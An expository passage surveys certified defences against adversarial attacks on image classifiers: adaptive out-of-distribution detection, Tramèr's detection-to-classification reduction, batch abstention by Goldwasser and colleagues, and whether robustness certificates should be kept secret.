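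A detector's certificates can hold even when it misses nearly every attack. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector that learns from the inputs it receives, with certified protection against attackers who try to corrupt this learning or drive up false alarms. The simulated attacker moved each out-of-distribution input towards its nearest legitimate neighbour, as measured by the network's internal features. Moving the inputs three-quarters of the way cut the detection rate from 61.5% to 0.4%. The certificates still held, because they limited corruption and false alarms but not missed attacks, and the false-alarm rate fell slightly.

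### Detecting the attack itself

Instead of looking for strange images, a detector could look for signs of tampering. Tramèr proved that this is nearly as hard as classifying the attacked images correctly. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels a clean image, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within a distance ε. From this detector, one can build a classifier that is robust out to ε/2:

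1. Run the detector on the received image. If the detector accepts it, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search for an accepted image within ε/2 and return that image's label.

If an attacker has moved the clean image by at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because the clean image is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted image the search finds is within ε/2 of the received image, so it is within ε of the clean one and has the correct label. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many for the same reason.

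The search is far too slow to give us a better classifier in practice, but Tramèr uses it to check ambitious claims. Suppose somebody claims that a detector handles 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly against every ℓ2 change of up to 4. This implies a very slow classifier that is robust on 60% of photographs against changes of up to 2, where Cohen and colleagues certified only 19%. Nobody knows how to use extra computing time to get such robustness. When Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known, and other researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

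Replacing the ℓ2 norm with a better measure of visible change wouldn't avoid the problem, because the proof works for any measure of distance. A reliable detector for smooth shadows of a given strength would imply that a slow classifier could be robust to shadows half as strong. Such a detector could exist, but defenders shouldn't expect detection to be an easy solution.

The definition counts a rejected clean image as an error, but a designer who accepts more of these errors can build a detector that catches more attacks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a detector that provably rejects every adversarial example within an ℓ2 budget, but also rejects some clean inputs. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method by Shumailov and colleagues, which guarantees that every input it flags is adversarial but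 misses some attacks. The newer guarantee covers only perturbations within the budget, so a larger, smooth perturbation may still go undetected.

### Abstaining on a whole batch

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a guarantee with no limit on the attacker's changes at all. In return, the learner must see a large batch of unlabelled test inputs together, and may refuse to classify some of them. Their algorithm, for tasks with two labels, works as follows:

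1. Train a classifier h on labelled examples.
2. Collect the test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen after studying h in full.
3. Look for another classifier c of the same type that agrees with h on nearly all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
4. Refuse every input on which c and h disagree, then repeat until no such c exists.

The proof assumes that some classifier of this type is always right. If h still made many mistakes on the accepted inputs, this perfect classifier would disagree with h on those mistakes while agreeing with it on nearly all the training examples. It would then qualify as c, and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped.

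The resulting error rate is roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and also the number of test inputs. The VC dimension d measures how flexible a type of classifier is. It is the largest number of inputs that classifiers of that type can label in every possible way. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general.

Of these guarantees, only this one covers a Shadow Attack perturbation of any size, because shading an image doesn't change its true label. It suits an operator who screens images in bulk, and it addresses the case where an attacker finds one successful image and submits it thousands of times. An ordinary abstaining classifier would accept every copy, but the batch algorithm can detect the cluster.

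It offers much less protection against a single spoofed image. With d = 100 and a million test inputs, and ignoring constants, an error rate of √(d/n) allows about 10,000 mistakes, and the attacker needs only one. For large neural networks, d is usually far greater than the number of training images, so the bound exceeds 100% and gives no useful guarantee. The experiments used small pictures of handwritten letters.

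The guarantee limits refusals only for inputs that resemble the training data. If an operator installs a new camera, the system may refuse many good images. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) develops the idea further. Its algorithms are not robust to small perturbations either, but they "may at least abstain" on perturbed inputs.

### Keeping certificates secret

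In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues used certificates to shorten their attacks, and concluded that operators should keep certificates confidential. Operators would also have to hide each label's share of the vote and give outsiders only the label, because anyone who knows those shares and the noise level σ can recompute the radius. The later position paper likewise recommends giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

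Secrecy would hinder an attacker who can only send images and read the replies. Maho and colleagues' attacks, which used only labels, needed very large perturbations. But the attacker could train a substitute model and attack that instead. Cullen and colleagues left the effectiveness of secrecy to future work.

Keeping certificates secret does little against the Shadow Attack or GhostCert, because both assume an attacker who has the network's weights and knows σ. That attacker can compute any certificate without the operator's help. The operator would have to hide the weights as well, which is impossible for models that anyone can download.

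Even perfect secrecy wouldn't help the operator judge whether an image that has already arrived was altered, because the operator would see the same label and radius with or without it. If the system visibly rejects images with a small radius, it also reveals part of the secret, since the attacker can learn from each reply whether the radius was above the threshold.
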